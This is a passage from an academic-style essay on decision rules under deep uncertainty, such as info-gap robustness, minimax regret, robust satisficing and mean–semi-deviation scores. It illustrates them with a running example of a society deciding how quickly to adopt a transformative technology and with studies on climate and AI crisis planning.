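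To analyse this, he replaces the wonderful result in the definition of opportuneness with a surprisingly bad one that would reveal a flaw in the estimate, and asks for the smallest *h* at which it could happen. He then proves that any decision that improves robustness at a given level of outcome worsens this new kind of opportuneness at the same level. The proof is short because both scores depend on the lowest outcome possible at each *h*. In the running example, an outcome of 0 becomes possible at an *h* of 0.5 with Fast and 1.5 with Gradual, so Fast is less robust but would expose an error sooner.

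Ben-Haim concludes that "no decision can both protect against adverse uncertainty and exploit favorable uncertainty". This conclusion is too broad because his theorem covers only bad surprises that people can learn from. He acknowledges in the same article that the usual measures of robustness and opportuneness can improve together, as they did when Gradual's estimate rose.

It's also odd to call a failure an opportunity unless people can recover from it. Ben-Haim sensibly suggests allocating resources for informative results "perhaps on a test case". A small trial of Fast could reveal a serious mistake with little harm, but a society that adopted Fast everywhere and lost 100 would learn of the mistake too late.

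### Sniedovich's critique

Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research (the mathematical study of decisions), is the theory's most persistent critic and has campaigned against its use in Australia since the end of 2006. In his *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he calls it a "voodoo decision theory" because its users put a doubtful estimate into a model and treat the result as reliable.

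Sniedovich's main objection is that the analysis is local. Analysts search outward from the estimate and stop at the first failure, so how an option performs beyond that point never affects its score. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be little better than a rumour, and there is no reason to think the truth is close to it. He compares this to hunting for treasure around Melbourne because of a wild guess, when the treasure could be anywhere in Australia.

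This can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that errors could be as large as 10. One option meets the requirement only for errors up to 1.5, while another fails only for errors between 1 and 1.1. The first has a robustness of 1.5 and the second has a robustness of 1, so the theory ranks the first higher, although the second succeeds over nearly the whole range. The scores would be the same even if errors could be as large as 1,000.

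The objection is much weaker when outcomes get steadily worse as errors grow. Suppose the same error affects both Gradual and Fast, in proportion to their scales. Gradual meets a requirement of 0 unless the error is worse than −1.5, and Fast meets it unless the error is worse than −0.5. Gradual succeeds whenever Fast does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities. This no longer holds if different errors affect the two options, or if a moderate error is more dangerous than a large one.

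Sniedovich also complains that the theory doesn't tell analysts to check how much their results depend on the estimate, but they can do so anyway. With the scales unchanged, the estimate for Fast would have to rise from 20 to more than 60 for Fast to become more robust than Gradual at a requirement of 0. The check helps only if the society can rule out an estimate that high, and it may be unable to do that for an unprecedented technology.

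Ben-Haim makes a more limited claim for robustness than the one Sniedovich attacks. He argues that high robustness justifies a decision if the uncertainty model represents realistic variation, and that the theory helps people explore their options but doesn't identify a single rational choice. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest part, judging what variation is realistic, to the people building the model. Engineers can often say how a load varies around its estimate, but under deep uncertainty the parties may not agree on an estimate.

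Sniedovich's other main objection is that robustness is maximin under a new name. *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) repeats the proof, which uses a game where the society picks an option and a value of *h*, and a hostile opponent then picks any outcome possible at that *h*. The society's payoff is *h* if the outcome meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. With Gradual and a requirement of 0, the society can safely pick an *h* of 1.5, but if it picks 1.6, the opponent can choose an outcome of −1 and reduce the payoff to 0. The highest payoff the society can guarantee with Gradual is therefore 1.5, which is Gradual's robustness. Choosing the most robust option thus means choosing the one with the highest guaranteed payoff, which is the maximin rule.

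Sniedovich adds that mathematicians have long called this measure the "radius of stability", a term he traces to around 1960, and have used it for small disturbances around a known value. Opportuneness corresponds to a game in which the opponent becomes a helper who picks the outcome the society most wants. He considers this far too optimistic for deep uncertainty, although the opportuneness score shows only that a windfall is possible.

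Ben-Haim had answered the maximin charge in 1999, before Sniedovich first made it in writing in 2006. In a passage that Sniedovich quotes, Ben-Haim says that robustness is "emphatically not a worst-case analysis" because *h* has no upper limit, so a worse event is always possible. Sniedovich replies that the worst case concerns the requirement, which an option either meets or fails at each *h*. Ben-Haim's 2019 summary of the theory still distinguishes info-gap analysis from maximin by saying that it doesn't presume knowledge of a worst case, and his 2024 article doesn't cite Sniedovich.

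Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but Ben-Haim's distinction matters in practice. If *h* has no limit, Gradual and Fast can both turn out arbitrarily badly, so maximin applied to their outcomes can't rank them, but robustness can. If the society did know the largest possible *h*, it could use maximin to choose the option with the highest guaranteed outcome. That would be Fast for an *h* below about 0.17, where the two robustness curves cross, and Gradual above it. An info-gap analysis instead starts with the outcome the society requires and finds how much error each option can tolerate.

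Calling the theory maximin therefore doesn't refute it, though it does undermine Ben-Haim's claim that info-gap theory is "radically different" from all other theories of decision under uncertainty. The criticism that the analysis is local is more serious, because it affects which option people choose. Sniedovich thinks that dealing properly with deep uncertainty requires testing each option across the whole range of possibilities, or at least across a sample large enough to represent it.

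## Robustness across many scenarios: regret and satisfactory performance

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for such tests around 2000, called Robust Decision Making. Analysts take a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it.

### Robust Decision Making step by step

Traditional scenario planners write two or three detailed stories about the future. In Robust Decision Making, a computer model generates hundreds or thousands of scenarios. Analysts repeat four steps:

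1. Propose several options and build a model that links each option to its results.
2. Run the model for every option across many scenarios, each a plausible combination of the uncertain inputs.
3. Find the combinations of inputs that make an option do badly.
4. Revise the options to deal with those failures, or add new ones, and run the model again.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe an early application by Robalino and Lempert, who asked in 2000 whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. Their model simulated a varied population whose energy choices affected the economy, which then affected later choices. They compared a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together. Some inputs had a single accepted value, while for others the evidence supported only a range. There were far too many possible combinations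 to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 representative ones. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision.

Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the new technologies brought increasing returns as their use spread or people learned about them by adopting them. They then worked out which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination did better when serious climate damage and an economy with these features both had at least a moderate probability. A government could therefore choose without agreeing on exact probabilities, much as the society in the running example could choose Fast if it knew only that the Worst scenario had a probability below 29%.

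The fourth step can matter more than the choice among the original options. The society would notice that Fast does terribly in the Worst scenario and look for a remedy, such as the emergency stop, which raised its worst result from −100 to −40 and lowered its best from 150 to 145.

Lempert and his colleagues say that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs but doesn't determine the best strategy. People still need a standard for choosing among the remaining options, and analysts usually use either regret or the number of scenarios with an acceptable result.

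There is little direct evidence that the method leads to better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that its long-run effects have not happened yet, and existing evaluations examine how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. They therefore think the case for its decision rules has to rest mostly on argument.

### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference, in a given scenario, between the best available result and the result of the option chosen. Leonard Savage set out the rule of minimax regret in 1951. It selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the running example, the best available results are 0, 0, 40 and 150, so the regrets are:

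| Option | Worst | Poor | Good | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 40 | 150 | 150 |
| Gradual | 20 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Fast | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The society chooses Gradual. Hold never loses anything, but it has the largest regret because it forgoes 150 in the Best scenario. Regret counts missed gains as much as losses, which addresses the complaint that rules without probabilities treat uncertainty purely as a threat. If the society adds a fourth option, Fast with an emergency stop, that option's largest regret is 40, less than half of Gradual's.

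Under minimax regret, as under maximin, a single scenario can determine the choice, but with minimax regret that scenario can be an invented windfall. If the society adds the far-fetched scenario in which Fast yields 1,000 and Gradual at most 60, Gradual's largest regret rises to at least 940, while Fast's remains 100, so the society should choose Fast under this rule.

A standing objection to choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret is that the choice can depend on options that nobody chooses. If the society removes Hold from the original menu, the best available result in the Worst scenario falls from 0 to −20. Fast's regret there falls from 100 to 80, which is now its largest regret. Gradual's largest regret is still 90, so the society switches from Gradual to Fast. It does so because it lost an option it had already rejected, although neither Gradual nor Fast has changed.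 Whoever draws up the menu could exploit this by adding an option that has no chance of winning.

A defender can reply that regret measures avoidable losses, and that Fast's loss is less avoidable when Hold is impossible. This reply makes some sense if officials expect to answer for their choice afterwards, since nobody can blame them for failing to do the impossible. It would also make the choice between Gradual and Fast depend on whether Hold is a real option, which it may not be for a country whose rivals will develop the technology anyway. But if the question is which of two policies is better for the people who live with the results, a third policy that nobody will adopt seems irrelevant.

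Analysts can reduce the problem by measuring regret against the best result that any policy could achieve in each scenario, including policies not under consideration. If that benchmark is 0 in the Worst scenario, removing Hold makes no difference, and Gradual still has the lower regret, at 90 compared with 100.

### Climate policy in a hundred model worlds

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of this kind. Economists had already applied minimax regret to climate policy, often by varying a few numbers in a single model. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which reviews such methods, describes maximin's recommendations as often too conservative.

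Rennels and colleagues built 100 model worlds by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of how warming damages the economy. For each world, they calculated the path of emission cuts that would maximise expected welfare in that world. They then ran each of the 100 policies in all 100 worlds and compared its welfare with that of the policy designed for each world, which gave 10,000 regrets. Within each world, they averaged over inputs whose probabilities they were willing to estimate, but they assigned no probabilities to the worlds.

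The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. About 80% of the candidate policies reach zero only after 2050, and 30% only after 2100. The policy that maximises expected welfare, with all 100 worlds treated as equally likely, reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy. Peak warming under the minimax-regret policy averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C, depending on the world. Across all 10,000 combinations of policy and world, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

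The rule favours rapid cuts because, in these models, emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the best policy's emissions by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes, on average, four times as much regret as falling short by the same amount, and the largest regret is fifteen times as large. The highest regrets occur in worlds where warming slows economic growth, so that the damage builds up over time instead of reducing output in a single year. Minimax regret is precautionary here because the largest avoidable loss is a harm. In the running example, the largest regrets of Hold and Gradual are missed gains, so the same rule counts against holding back.

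This result depends on which scenarios the analysis included. It used five estimates of climate damage, but its two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same earlier model and differ only in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon dioxide than people emit. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If rapid cuts could be far more expensive than this model allows, the regret from cutting too fast would be larger and the gap between the two mistakes smaller.

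They also report that choosing the policy with the lowest average regret leads to zero emissions by 2050, and conclude that the result isn't very sensitive to how one uses regret. This support is weaker than it appears, because average regret is the average of the best possible results minus the policy's average result. With equal weights, minimising it is therefore the same as maximising average welfare. In the table, average regret is 47.5 for Hold, 32.5 for Gradual and 27.5 for Fast, the same ranking as expected utility gives with equal probabilities. The slower climate policy maximises average welfare, so it should also have the lowest average regret, unless the researchers optimised it under different constraints. It wasn't selected because it wasn't one of the 100 candidates. The contrast between minimax regret and equal probabilities still stands, but the agreement between the two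 uses of regret is probably due in large part to the list of candidates.

### Counting satisfactory scenarios

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon observed in the 1950s that people often look for an option that meets their requirements instead of the best possible one, which he called satisficing. Under deep uncertainty, analysts can set a minimum acceptable result and count the scenarios in which each option reaches it. In the running example, the counts are:

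| Minimum acceptable result | Hold | Gradual | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The threshold determines whether the upside counts. At a threshold of 0, Fast's 150 in the Best scenario counts no more than Hold's 0, so the society chooses Hold, as it would under maximin. At 40, Hold is never acceptable and Fast is the best option.

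Gradual does not win outright at any threshold, although minimax regret selects it. At a threshold of −20, it ties with Hold because both are acceptable in every scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that people could treat robust satisficing as a requirement and use other criteria to choose among the options that meet it. A society that could tolerate a loss of 20 might then prefer Gradual to Hold for its possible gains.

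Counting failures also leaves out their size. At a threshold of 0, Fast fails by 10 in the Poor scenario and by 100 in the Worst, and each counts as one failure. A related metric, undesirable deviations, accounts for size by adding up how far an option's worse results fall below its median.

A count does avoid Sniedovich's main objection to info-gap robustness, because it covers all the scenarios instead of stopping at the first failure.

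Whether a threshold makes sense depends on the problem. McPhail and colleagues recommend satisficing where there is a genuine constraint, as when a city's water supply must meet demand. In that case, running short is a distinct kind of failure, and a large surplus has little value. The benefits of a powerful technology have no such obvious limit. If one official requires only that people end up no worse off and another requires an improvement of 40, they will choose opposite options from the same table because their values differ.

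### When the measures agree

McPhail and colleagues offer a way to compare these measures by breaking each one into three transformations. Analysts first decide whether to keep each result as it is, convert it to a regret, or mark it as acceptable or unacceptable. They then choose which scenarios to use. Finally, they combine the numbers from those scenarios, for example by averaging them. Maximin keeps the results as they are and uses only the worst one. Minimax regret converts them to regrets and uses only the largest. Satisficing marks each result as acceptable or unacceptable and averages over all the scenarios.

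To find out how often the choice of measure matters, they compared ten measures on three water-management problems:

| Problem | Options | Scenarios | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Adelaide, Australia | 72 | 125 | Reliability of the water supply |
| Lake Como, Italy | 19 | 28 | Flood prevention and irrigation |
| The Waas, an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta | 11 | 3,000 | Flood damage and deaths |

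The paper compared every pair of measures by how often both ranked two options in the same order. Minimax regret agreed with a simple average over all scenarios in 89% to 100% of cases. Maximin and minimax regret agreed in 89% to 98% of cases for Lake Como and the Waas, but in only 46% for Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide options had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, so maximin ranked them equally.

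Two measures tended to rank options similarly when they processed the numbers in similar ways, especially in the last step, and when one option did better than the other in most of the relevant scenarios. In the running example, Fast is better than Gradual in two scenarios and worse in the other two. This explains why averaging favours Fast and minimax regret favours Gradual, even though the two measures showed high agreement in the comparison. The ten measures didn't include satisficing, so the comparison doesn't show how often a count of acceptable scenarios would agree with the rest.

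McPhail and colleagues rate minimax regret, like maximin, as highly risk-averse because both use only an extreme value, though they call such ratings subjective. The risk-averse label is misleading when the largest regret is a missed gain, because a society that adopts a technology for fear of missing a windfall isn't risk-averse in the usual sense.

### Hidden probabilities

People use these methods because they don't trust probabilities, but counting scenarios may bring probabilities back in, because counting each scenario once seems to treat them all as equally likely. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in 1972 that their own measure of robustness gave the same answers as assuming equal probabilities and valuing acceptable results at 1 and all others at 0.

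The weights don't affect the winner in the running example. Hold is acceptable in every scenario when the threshold is 0 or lower, and at any higher threshold Fast is acceptable wherever Gradual is. In other cases, the winner depends on how the analyst divides the future into scenarios, as it does with equal probabilities. A plan that is acceptable only in the Worst and Poor scenarios beats one that is acceptable only in the Best by two to one, but loses by three to two if the analyst splits the Best scenario into three versions.

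Analysts can instead count the probability distributions under which each option performs satisfactorily. Suppose again that the Worst scenario has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 and the other three are equally likely. If the society requires an expected utility of at least 10, Gradual meets this requirement across 86% of that range, Fast across 71%, and Hold across none of it, so the society chooses Gradual.

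Mogensen and Thorstad find this approach attractive because a policy that is best according to one estimate may be catastrophic according to many others that are consistent with the evidence. Rules such as maxmin expected utility have a similar fault, since they depend on one or two extreme distributions and ignore the moderate ones. But calling 86% of the range "more" than 71% requires a measure of how much of the range each distribution represents. If that measure is itself a probability, then by an argument of Savage's, the society has a single probability after all. If it gives equal weight to every value from 0.1 to 0.4, it should assign the Worst scenario a probability of 0.25.

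Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the society may think no single distribution is correct, because its evidence supports only the whole range. A measure over the range then isn't the probability that any particular distribution is correct, so Savage's argument doesn't apply. They aren't sure this will persuade people, because researchers in the field often call probabilities unknown, which suggests that there is a correct distribution to discover. They also concede that this reply doesn't help when analysts count scenarios, because exactly one scenario will turn out to be true. Counting scenarios is more common, so the charge of hidden probabilities is serious. Even for distributions, someone has to choose the measure, and a different choice could change which option ranks first.

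### Why settle for satisfactory?

Someone who cares about robustness could still choose the option that is *best* in the largest number of cases, as the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. In the running example, Fast has the highest expected utility over 65% of the range from 0.1 to 0.4 and Gradual over the other 35%, so Starr's rule selects Fast. Satisficing with a threshold of 10 selects Gradual instead.

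Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by comparing the distributions to voters. Under Starr's rule, each voter names only her favourite option. Under robust satisficing, she approves of every option she finds acceptable, and the option with the most approvals wins. This is called approval voting, and one of its advantages is that similar candidates don't take votes from each other. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If each voter can name only one option and someone proposes a second combined policy with a larger subsidy, the 60% may split evenly, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, the 60% can approve of both combined policies, so they don't have to split their votes.

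The same thing happens in the table if the society considers two nearly identical versions of Fast, each the best over half of the 65%. Each version then gets about 32%, and Gradual wins under Starr's rule with 35%. The choice between Fast and Gradual shouldn't depend on how many versions of Fast someone has written down, so this is a good reason to prefer approval voting.

However, it does not specify the threshold. If the society requires an expected utility of 20 instead of 10, Fast is acceptable over 50% of the range and Gradual over only 14%. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against defining "satisfactory" as having low regret, although researchers who use Robust Decision Making often do. At the extreme, a voter who approves only of options with no regret approves only of her favourite, and the advantage of approval voting disappears. A regret threshold would also make her approval of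 one option depend on which other options are available.

### Scenario planning for AI

Governments mostly prepare for AI as they do for other dangers, by ranking risks according to likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should instead test their ability to respond across many scenarios. The paper cites Britain's experience with Covid-19. An influenza pandemic had topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country had not prepared for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

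They think nobody has yet seriously applied this kind of planning to AI. Existing work, including a RAND plan for losing control of an AI system, covers single threats or a few hand-picked scenarios. They therefore ran a pilot on four kinds of crisis: concentration of power, loss of control, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gave eight combinations. The research team then judged whether a government capability would be usable, necessary and effective in each scenario, and how much harm it might do to others.

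They used these ratings to calculate the share of scenarios in which each capability met a given standard, a form of satisficing. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every standard. The exception was the standard that required a capability to stop a crisis by itself. Mobilising institutions met it in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%, the highest share.

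Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most standards continue to give similar rankings, a government could act before settling its attitude to risk. They treat their own rankings as tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The similarity also results partly from how the standards are defined. Four of the five require the same minimum level of effectiveness, and the one that ranks capabilities differently requires a higher minimum. McPhail and colleagues likewise found, in their work on water, that measures that process the numbers in similar ways usually produce similar rankings.

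The pilot covers only crises, and when several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team preferred the most severe one. This is reasonable for emergency planning, but the ratings can't help anyone choose between Hold, Gradual and Fast, because no scenario shows what a society would gain from the technology. The choice of scenarios can distort even emergency planning. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American national planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards that threat.

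The pilot also relies on the team's judgments instead of a model that calculates the results of each policy, so it omits the simulation step of Robust Decision Making. Some economic models of AI could supply that step. Jones, for example, found the best level of spending on AI safety for each of his random draws and averaged these levels. To test robustness, an analyst would instead fix a level of spending, run it through all the draws, and look for the conditions in which it was far too little or far too much.

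## Semi-deviation: counting only the shortfalls

Counting satisfactory scenarios ignores how far an option falls short. The usual way to account for size is the standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives a simple cautious score, but this score can fall when an option improves.

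Suppose an option yields 0 in each of four equally likely scenarios, and a change raises its result in the Best scenario to 100 without affecting the others. The mean rises from 0 to 25, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 43, so the score falls from 0 to about −18. A society that used this score would therefore reject the change, even though it makes no scenario worse.

Semi-deviation fixes this problem by counting only the results below the mean. The improved option has a semi-deviation of about 22, so its mean minus semi-deviation rises from 0 to about 3. The windfall still adds to the penalty, because the three results of 0 are now below the mean of 25, but the penalty is now smaller than the gain in the mean.

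### From safety first to semi-variance

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety first" rule for investors. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes the rule as minimising the probability of ending below a disaster level chosen beforehand. If the society in the running example sets that level at −50, Fast has a 25% chance of disaster, while Hold and Gradual have none. The rule treats a loss of 51 and a loss of 5,000 alike.

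In the same year, Harry Markowitz founded modern portfolio theory on the variance of returns, the square of the standard deviation. His 1959 book also considered the semi-deviation and recognised its advantages, but he kept the standard deviation for reasons of "cost, convenience, and familiarity" (Estrada, 2025, *Volatility*). Computers have since removed most of the cost. When he received the Nobel prize, Markowitz called semi-variance "more plausible than variance as a measure of risk".

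Let *x* be an option's result in a scenario, *p* the probability of that scenario, and *m* the option's mean. Summing over all scenarios,

lower semi-variance = Σ *p* × (*m* − *x*)², counting only scenarios where *x* is below *m*;

upper semi-variance = Σ *p* × (*x* − *m*)², counting only scenarios where *x* is above *m*;

semi-deviation = √(lower semi-variance).

The semi-variances below and above the mean add up to the variance. Gradual has a mean of 15 and falls short of it by 35 in the Worst scenario and by 15 in the Poor one. The squares of these shortfalls are 1,225 and 225. A quarter of their sum is 362.5, and the square root of that, the semi-deviation, is 19.0. The analyst divides by all four scenarios, including the two without a shortfall, so a rare shortfall counts for less than a common one.

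She can also replace *m* with a fixed target, such as 0 or the return on a safe investment. *Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions* traces the early literature from Roy's rule to the "lower partial moments" of the 1970s. A lower partial moment raises each shortfall below a target to some power and averages the results. A power of 2 gives the semi-variance around that target.

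### The absolute version

Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. The absolute semi-deviation is the average unsquared shortfall below the mean, Σ *p* × (*m* − *x*) over the scenarios where *x* is below *m*. For Gradual it is (35 + 15)/4 = 12.5.

The average excess above the mean is also 12.5 for Gradual, from (5 + 45)/4. This excess equals the average shortfall for every option, because deviations above and below a mean cancel out. Subtracting the absolute semi-deviation is therefore the same as subtracting half the average distance from the mean in either direction, which penalizes upside as much as downside, despite the measure's name.

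Suppose a steady plan yields 10 in three scenarios and −30 in the Worst, while a long shot yields −10 in three scenarios and 30 in the Best. Both have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 17.3 and an absolute semi-deviation of 7.5. Only the squared version of the semi-deviation differs, at 15 for the steady plan and 8.7 for the long shot.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, give a more worrying example. One gamble wins or loses 20 with equal chances. Another has a 1% chance of winning 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, and otherwise yields nothing. Both have an absolute semi-deviation of 10, although any risk-averse person would prefer the first. Squaring the shortfalls gives semi-deviations of 14 and 100. Many analysts still use the absolute version because it leads to linear problems, which computers solve quickly. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński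 advise them to break ties by choosing the option with the smaller standard deviation.

### The rule in the running example

The rule subtracts *k* times the semi-deviation from the mean, where *k* sets how much the society minds shortfalls:

score = mean − *k* × semi-deviation.

| Option | Mean | Semi-deviation | Score at *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
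| Gradual | 15 | 19.0 | 13.1 | 5.5 | −4.0 |
| Fast | 20 | 61.8 | 13.8 | −10.9 | −41.8 |

With equal probabilities, Fast scores highest if *k* is below about 0.12, Gradual from there up to about 0.79, and Hold above that. At *k* = 0 the rule maximises expected utility. Any higher *k* adds caution beyond what the utilities already contain, and an expected utility maximiser would object to it.

No evidence about the technology can show whether *k* should be 0.1 or 0.5, and the same is true of Hurwicz's weight on the best result. But there is a good argument that *k* should not exceed 1.

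### Stochastic dominance and the limit on *k*

Stochastic dominance lets us compare gambles without knowing exactly how cautious someone is. One option has first-order dominance over another if it is no more likely to end at or below any given outcome level, and is less likely to for at least one level. Everyone who prefers more to less should then choose it.

Second-order dominance uses average shortfalls instead of probabilities. An option's average shortfall is how far it falls below a target on average, counting 0 whenever it reaches the target. One option has second-order dominance over another if its average shortfall is never larger, whatever the target, and is smaller for at least one target. Everyone who prefers more to less and is averse to risk should then choose the dominant option.

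This doesn't settle the choice between Hold, Gradual and Fast. An option can't dominate another with a higher mean, so Hold can't dominate Gradual and Gradual can't dominate Fast. The option with the higher mean in each pair can't dominate either, because its worst result is worse than the other's.

The emergency stop raises Fast's worst result to −40 and lowers its best to 145. Plain Fast is still better in the Best scenario, so there is no first-order dominance, but the version with the stop has a smaller or equal average shortfall at every target. With a target of 0, for example, its average shortfall is 12.5, compared with 27.5 for plain Fast. A society that accepts equal probabilities and is at all averse to risk should include the stop, even if it hasn't agreed on *k*.

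Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that the mean minus *k* times the semi-deviation never ranks an option below one that it dominates in this sense, provided *k* is at most 1. In the simplest case, an improvement makes no result worse and raises the mean by 25. Each shortfall below the mean can then grow by at most 25, and so can the semi-deviation. With *k* at most 1, the penalty can't grow by more than the mean does.

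If *k* is above 1, the semi-deviation can have the same fault as the standard deviation. At *k* = 1.2, the option that yields 0, 0, 0 and 100 scores 25 − 26 = −1, so the society would again refuse the free lottery ticket. No higher limit on *k* would work for every gamble. For a free chance of a windfall that fails with probability *q*, the mean is 1/√*q* times the semi-deviation. This ratio is always above 1 but approaches 1 as the windfall becomes less likely.

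*On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) later extended the result to shortfalls raised to higher powers. The weight on the semi-deviation again must not exceed the weight on the mean. The paper also showed that the squared version respects third-order dominance, which ranks more pairs of options because it assumes that people would rather have uncertainty among their good results than among their bad ones. The long shot dominates the steady plan in this sense.

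The long shot's losses are small, while the steady plan's one loss is three times as large. A society worried about catastrophe therefore has reason to prefer the long shot, even though it loses money three times out of four and neither plan is better on average.

### Coherence

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet, and called measures that meet them coherent. For a score where higher is better, the conditions are:

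1. Monotonicity: if one option does at least as well as another in every scenario, its score is at least as high.
2. Translation: adding a sure amount to every result raises the score by that amount.
3. Homogeneity: doubling every result doubles the score.
4. Diversification: holding two options together scores at least as high as the sum of their separate scores.

The mean minus the standard deviation fails monotonicity, as the lottery ticket example showed. The mean minus *k* times the semi-deviation meets all four conditions if *k* is between 0 and 1. The semi-deviation isn't coherent by itself, because adding a sure 10 to every result leaves it unchanged.

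The second and third conditions matter because a utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so multiplying every number in the table by ten shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose the society subtracts 0.02 times the semi-variance, without taking the square root. Gradual then scores 15 − 7.25 = 7.75 and is the best option. If every number in the table is multiplied by ten, Gradual scores 150 − 725 = −575, and the society switches to Hold.

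*Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures* (Kalogerias and Powell, 2018) generalises the semi-deviation so that analysts can choose how much weight to give different parts of the range. An analyst might, for example, ignore the first 10 units of any shortfall if small shortfalls do no harm. Most of these versions give up homogeneity, but they still meet the monotonicity and translation conditions, and a mixture of two options still scores at least as high as the weighted average of their scores. This trade-off is reasonable if the results are in dollars or tonnes, but if they are utilities, the analyst has to restate the 10 whenever she changes the unit.

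### How much caution the rule allows

The limit on *k* also limits how much caution a semi-deviation rule can justify. Consider again the choice behind the break-even formula for transformative AI, where extinction is worth 0, success is worth *U*₁ and doing without the technology is worth *U*₀ for certain. If the chance of extinction is δ, the mean is (1 − δ)*U*₁ and the semi-deviation is √δ times the mean, so going ahead is worthwhile if

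(1 − δ)(1 − *k*√δ)*U*₁ > *U*₀.

The highest acceptable risks are then:

| Value of success compared with doing without | *k* = 0 (expected utility) | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Twice as high | 50% | 16% |
| 35 times as high | 97% | 77% |

The rule is strictest relative to expected utility when success would bring only a modest improvement. A 1% chance of extinction lowers the expected value of going ahead by 1%, but at *k* = 1 it lowers the score by nearly 11%, because the square root of a small probability is much larger than the probability itself.

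The last row uses Bostrom's figures of 1,400 years of life with superintelligence and 40 without. Someone who accepts those figures should launch at a 75% risk, even at the highest *k* that respects dominance. Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse such a gamble at a 20% risk, and aversion to shortfalls, as this rule measures it, can't explain that refusal.

### Why measure from the mean?

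Critics can object that the mean is an arbitrary threshold. A result of 10 counts as a shortfall for Fast, whose mean is 20, but would count as a gain for an option with a mean of 5, even though it is the same result for the people who live with it.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński reply that an analyst who measures reward by the mean should count every result below it as part of the risk. Using the mean is also practical because the analyst doesn't have to set a separate target. In *Absolute semi-deviation risk measure for ordering problem with transportation cost*, Venkatachalam and Ntaimo (2016) consider a buyer who orders several products from one supplier without knowing what customers will want. They point out that a good target is hard to set unless the user knows the problem and its uncertainties extremely well.

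The choice of reference point can nevertheless change the decision:

| Reference point | Hold | Gradual | Fast | Best option as *k* rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each option's mean | 0 | 19.0 | 61.8 | Fast to 0.12, Gradual to 0.79, then Hold |
| A target of 0 | 0 | 10 | 50.2 | Fast to 0.12, Gradual to 1.5, then Hold |
| A target of 30 | 30 | 29.6 | 68.0 | Fast to 0.13, then Gradual |

With a target of 30, Hold falls short by 30 in every scenario, so Gradual scores higher at every *k*. When the society measures from the mean, Hold has no shortfalls, and it would still have none if it yielded −100 in every scenario. A guaranteed disaster therefore has a semi-deviation of 0 and lowers the score only through the mean.

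If a society has a real threshold, such as the income below which people go hungry, it should use that as the target. It would then not need to limit *k*. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński credit R. Burr Porter with showing in 1974 that semi-variance around a fixed target is consistent with stochastic dominance, and this holds however heavily the society weights the semi-variance. Where there is no such threshold, the mean is a tolerable default. As long as *k* is at most 1, an odd reference point can't make a good option look disastrous, because the score can never fall below the option's worst result.

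### What happens to the gains

The rule doesn't reward good surprises separately. Suppose Gradual yielded 40 in both the Good and Best scenarios instead of 20 and 60. The mean, the shortfalls and the score would all be unchanged, even though a society that hopes for a windfall would prefer the original and one that dislikes uncertainty of any kind would prefer the change.

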